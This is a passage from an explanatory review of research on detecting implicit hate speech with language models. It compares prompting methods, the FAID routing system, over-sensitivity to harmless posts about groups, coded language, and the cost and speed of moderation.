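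Having models write their own reasoning has produced mixed results. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 human-labelled texts from ToxiGen, 100 about each of six groups. Nearly all of ToxiGen's hateful texts are implicit.

| Method | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
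|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42.2% | 2.3% |
| A few labelled examples | 51.3% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| Consultation with background knowledge | 75.0% | 3.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised recall by 17 points and false alarms by only two. In the last method, one copy of Gemini makes a first decision and, if unsure, calls another copy that has Wikipedia material about the group. For a text whose writer wants America to return to how things were in the South, this material could include the history of segregation. This method caught more hateful texts than any other while flagging few harmless ones, so background knowledge probably helped.

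It is unclear how much the consultation contributes. Without it, the first copy caught 35 percent of the hateful texts on average and none of those about LGBTQ people, less than Gemini caught when asked directly. The first copy may have left decisions to the second, which had been removed. The system also receives the name of the target group with each text.

*Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Latent Hatred to 62.2 percent, from 69.0 percent with a plain question. A small model may write poor explanations and then follow them. In Su and colleagues' test, a model that reasons before it answers also did worse, with GPT-OSS-20B flagging fewer of the subtle texts than the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

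### Matching the method to the missing information

Wang, Tao and colleagues argue that implicit messages differ in what a reader needs in order to understand them, so a single method can't suit them all. Their system, FAID, sorts each message into one of three types and then classifies it with a method designed for that type.

| Type | What the reader needs | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
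| Shallow | Only the words | "He only got the job because he is black." | A small BERT model |
| Targeted | Knowledge of the group or event alluded to | The remark about the crime rate | GPT-4 explains the message, and BERT classifies the message and explanation together |
| Context-dependent | The missing situation | "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." | GPT-4 infers the situation with the help of a list of rules |

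Another BERT model sorts the messages into the three types by filling in a blank in a sentence that defines them. It trained on only five examples of each type, and it agreed with human annotators on 85 percent of the messages from Latent Hatred. For targeted messages, the prompt to GPT-4 doesn't suggest whether the message is hateful, so that the explanation won't bias BERT towards either label. BERT then labels the unlabelled test messages, and the system trains further on those that several versions of the model label the same way.

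The rules for context-dependent messages come from trial and error on ten labelled examples. GPT-4 classifies an example and cites the rules it used. Further prompts have it criticise that reasoning, revise the rules, and reject changes that fit only that example. It retries the example with the new rules, and the cycle repeats until the answer is right or it reaches the limit on attempts.

FAID's accuracy on Latent Hatred was 69.6 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for GPT-4 with five labelled examples in its prompt. On SBIC the figures were 82.3 and 75.4 percent, and FAID also did better on two Chinese datasets. Its advantage over the best competitor on Latent Hatred, DuPL, is less clear. DuPL, in which language models debate the possible hateful elements of a message, had lower accuracy (66.9 percent) but a higher F1 (74.0 to FAID's 71.5).

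Wang and colleagues also tried each method on the other two types. The table gives the accuracy on Latent Hatred, with the method FAID uses for each type in bold.

| Type of message | Small BERT model | Explanation and further training | GPT-4 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **63.7%** | 52.6% | 71.0% |
| Targeted | 60.4% | **81.2%** | 72.5% |
| Context-dependent | 60.4% | 63.9% | **68.1%** |

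The full system was least accurate on shallow messages, which one would expect to be the easiest. This is partly because FAID assigns them the method that uses the fewest resources. GPT-4 with rules would have been seven points more accurate on them. Even so, the small BERT model was barely more accurate on shallow messages than on the other two types, and GPT-4 with rules was slightly more accurate on targeted messages than on shallow ones. On SBIC, by contrast, both methods were most accurate on shallow messages.

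A likely reason for the difference is that few hateful tweets in Latent Hatred contain swearwords, so a tweet's meaning can be obvious without any of the words that a small classifier relies on. The types also cover harmless messages, and "shallow" means only that a reader needs no outside information. In another example, FAID flagged a Chinese compliment to a video game player because it contains swearing.

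FAID's best result, 81.2 percent on targeted messages, may be partly due to training on the test messages, though without their labels. A platform could train this way on a day's worth of posts, but not on a single post that needs an immediate decision.

The comparisons with GPT-4 used very few labelled examples. The BERT model that ElSherief and colleagues trained on thousands of labelled tweets was 78.3 percent accurate on Latent Hatred in 2021. The two tests may not contain the same tweets, but the nine-point difference suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is still hard to beat on this dataset for a platform with plenty of labelled messages.

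### Flagging harmless messages about vulnerable groups

Language models can also make the opposite error, flagging harmless messages because of the group or subject they mention. *Don't Go to Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes this over-sensitivity, along with problems in how well models' confidence matches their accuracy.

A model can raise its recall on implicit hate speech by flagging more text, without understanding it any better. With no labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B caught 76.0 percent of the hateful tweets in Kim and Lee's test on Latent Hatred, compared with 66.0 percent for ElSherief and colleagues' BERT. But Qwen also flagged 34 percent of the harmless tweets, while BERT's published scores imply a rate of about 14 percent. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall leaves 42 points for Qwen and 52 for BERT, so Qwen was worse at distinguishing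 hateful tweets from harmless ones.

Kim and Lee measure over-sensitivity as recall minus precision, which was 17.6 points for Qwen. A weakness of this measure is that precision depends on how common hate speech is in the test. About 39 percent of the test tweets were hateful. The same model would have scored about 7 points if half the tweets had been hateful, and about 56 if a tenth had been. The measure is still useful for comparing methods on the same test, as Kim and Lee do.

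They reduced over-sensitivity by choosing relevant examples for the prompt. For each tweet, their method searches the training data for labelled tweets about the same group, or for tweets with similar wording if the first search finds nothing close enough. With eight such examples, Qwen's recall rose slightly to 77.7 percent, and the share of harmless tweets flagged fell from 34 to 23 percent. Eight random examples had hardly changed either figure. Including both hateful and harmless tweets about a group probably makes the group's name a weaker signal of hate. The method still missed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which Qwen described as a personal opinion.

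Offensive words cause many of the false alarms, but not all of them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven language models on harmless comments from Civil Comments. Every model flagged comments with offensive terms more often than comments without them. The commercial models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised fewer false alarms than the open ones, and larger models raised fewer than smaller ones from the same group. Some false alarms were on comments with no offensive terms, such as "Yes you are.", which GPT-3.5 Turbo called toxic. Such comments accounted for about half of GPT-4o's false alarms, although they made up most of the data.

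To test whether the topic affects false positives, the researchers introduced 5,000 harmless comments by saying that each came from a discussion about a certain topic. Compared with a neutral introduction, mentioning politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for Llama 3.1. These effects are real but tiny. In a related analysis of the scenarios that models generated for harmless comments, false positives were linked much more strongly to politics than to race. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that mentions of racial minorities are the main cause of over-sensitivity in these models, at least for general toxicity.

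Newer models still make this error. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on machine-written texts about 34 identity groups. The model caught 91.8 percent of the hateful texts, missing 270, but it also flagged about 18 percent of the harmless ones, 748 in total. Its F1 score was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, but 0.96 for texts about Christians.

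GPT-5-mini also missed half of the most subtle texts in *SoftHateBench*. The prompts and texts differ, but the two results suggest that a model can be too quick to flag open discussion about a group as hateful and still miss hate expressed as a polite argument against that group.

Not all models are over-sensitive, however. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled almost all of the harmless ToxiGen texts as harmless but missed more than half of the hateful ones. A developer could in principle correct either tendency by moving the decision threshold, but a model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to move. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports precision and recall for GPT-5.1 because that model outputs a class, whereas other classifiers can be assessed over their whole range of scores.

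Changing the prompt can have a similar effect to moving a threshold, but is much harder to control. In Kim and Lee's comparison, replacing a plain question with a fill-in-the-blank prompt raised Qwen's F1 from 43.9 to 65.7 but lowered its accuracy from 69.0 to 64.9 percent, most likely because Qwen flagged far more tweets, both hateful and non-hateful.

Asking the model for a probability would restore the threshold only if the probabilities were well calibrated. Of the messages that a calibrated model rates 80 percent likely to be hateful, about 80 percent are hateful. If a model gives nearly every message about immigrants a rating of 90 percent, a moderator can't use the ratings to decide which messages to read first.

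### Coded language and knowledge that dates

*SoftHateBench* gives only modest support for the expectation that large language models have their greatest advantage in knowing coded political language. The expectation arises because a fine-tuned BERT is unlikely to learn a term that is rare in its training data. When the reasoned arguments referred to a group indirectly instead of by name, GPT5-mini's recall fell from 70.4 to 49.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 35.7 to 18.4 percent.

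People had trouble with these references too. The annotators could identify the target in 99.8 percent of the texts that named the group and in 75.6 percent of those that didn't. Some of the references were therefore too vague for anyone to be sure of the target, and a model that didn't flag those texts was arguably right.

One model, Qwen3Guard-4B, showed the opposite pattern. This small model, built for moderation, flagged 27.7 percent of the arguments that named the group and 70.8 percent of those that referred to it indirectly. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to coded references. But the model may have been reacting to unusual wording, and only a test with harmless texts could show which explanation is right.

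A language model learns what a coded term means from text written before its training ended. If a community later gives an ordinary word a coded meaning, the model can't detect it unless the context reveals it. Outdated associations can also cause false alarms, for instance when a term becomes so widely known that most people who use it are discussing or mocking it.

Gajewska and her co-authors let a model look terms up on Wikipedia, which helps with established history such as segregation. It probably helps less with new slang, because someone has to document a term before the model can look it up. Even with this information, their system missed a remark that most of the people who serve and clean at the cinema are Asian, which reads like a plain observation.

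The age of the test data also matters. The tweets in Latent Hatred date from 2015 to 2017, and journalists and researchers have since explained many of the terms in them. A model trained on those explanations may do well on these tweets and still fail on very recent terms.

### Cost and speed

Small classifiers are much faster. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* gives the average time per message on SBIC for four systems. ConPrompt is a BERT model pretrained for implicit hate speech, and Soft is BERT with a learned prompt.

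| System | Seconds per message | Language model calls per message | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.03 | 0 | 66.6% |
| ConPrompt | 0.05 | 0 | 67.7% |
| FAID | 1.84 | about 0.7 | 82.3% |
| DuPL | 6.40 | about 2.5 | 79.6% |

Processing a million messages one after another would take ConPrompt 14 hours, FAID three weeks and DuPL more than ten weeks. A platform could run many requests in parallel, but it would still pay for each one. The times for FAID and DuPL include waiting for GPT-4's servers to respond, so they would change with the provider and the model.

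The accuracy figures understate how well the small classifiers can perform, because ConPrompt was trained on only 800 messages and Soft on even fewer. With that limited training, ConPrompt was 59.5 percent accurate on Latent Hatred, almost 19 points below ElSherief and colleagues' fully trained BERT.

Prices are harder to compare. Becker and colleagues budgeted 15 dollars for labelling with GPT-5-mini, and their new dataset has 16,524 texts, which works out to roughly 900 dollars per million texts. A researcher can easily afford this, but a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day would have to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars daily.

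One compromise is to have a small classifier handle most messages and send only the difficult ones to a language model, but this depends on recognising which messages are difficult. When Wang, Tao and colleagues replaced FAID's sorting step with an ordinary BERT classifier, it chose the right type for only 49 percent of SBIC's messages, and the whole system's accuracy fell from 82.3 to 51.9 percent. Something other than wrong sorting probably contributed to the drop, because each of the three methods was at least 66 percent accurate on every type of message in SBIC.

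Implicit hate speech makes this arrangement risky. If the small classifier confidently labels a polite but hateful message about a neighbourhood's crime rate as harmless, the message never reaches the language model, even if that model would have interpreted it correctly.
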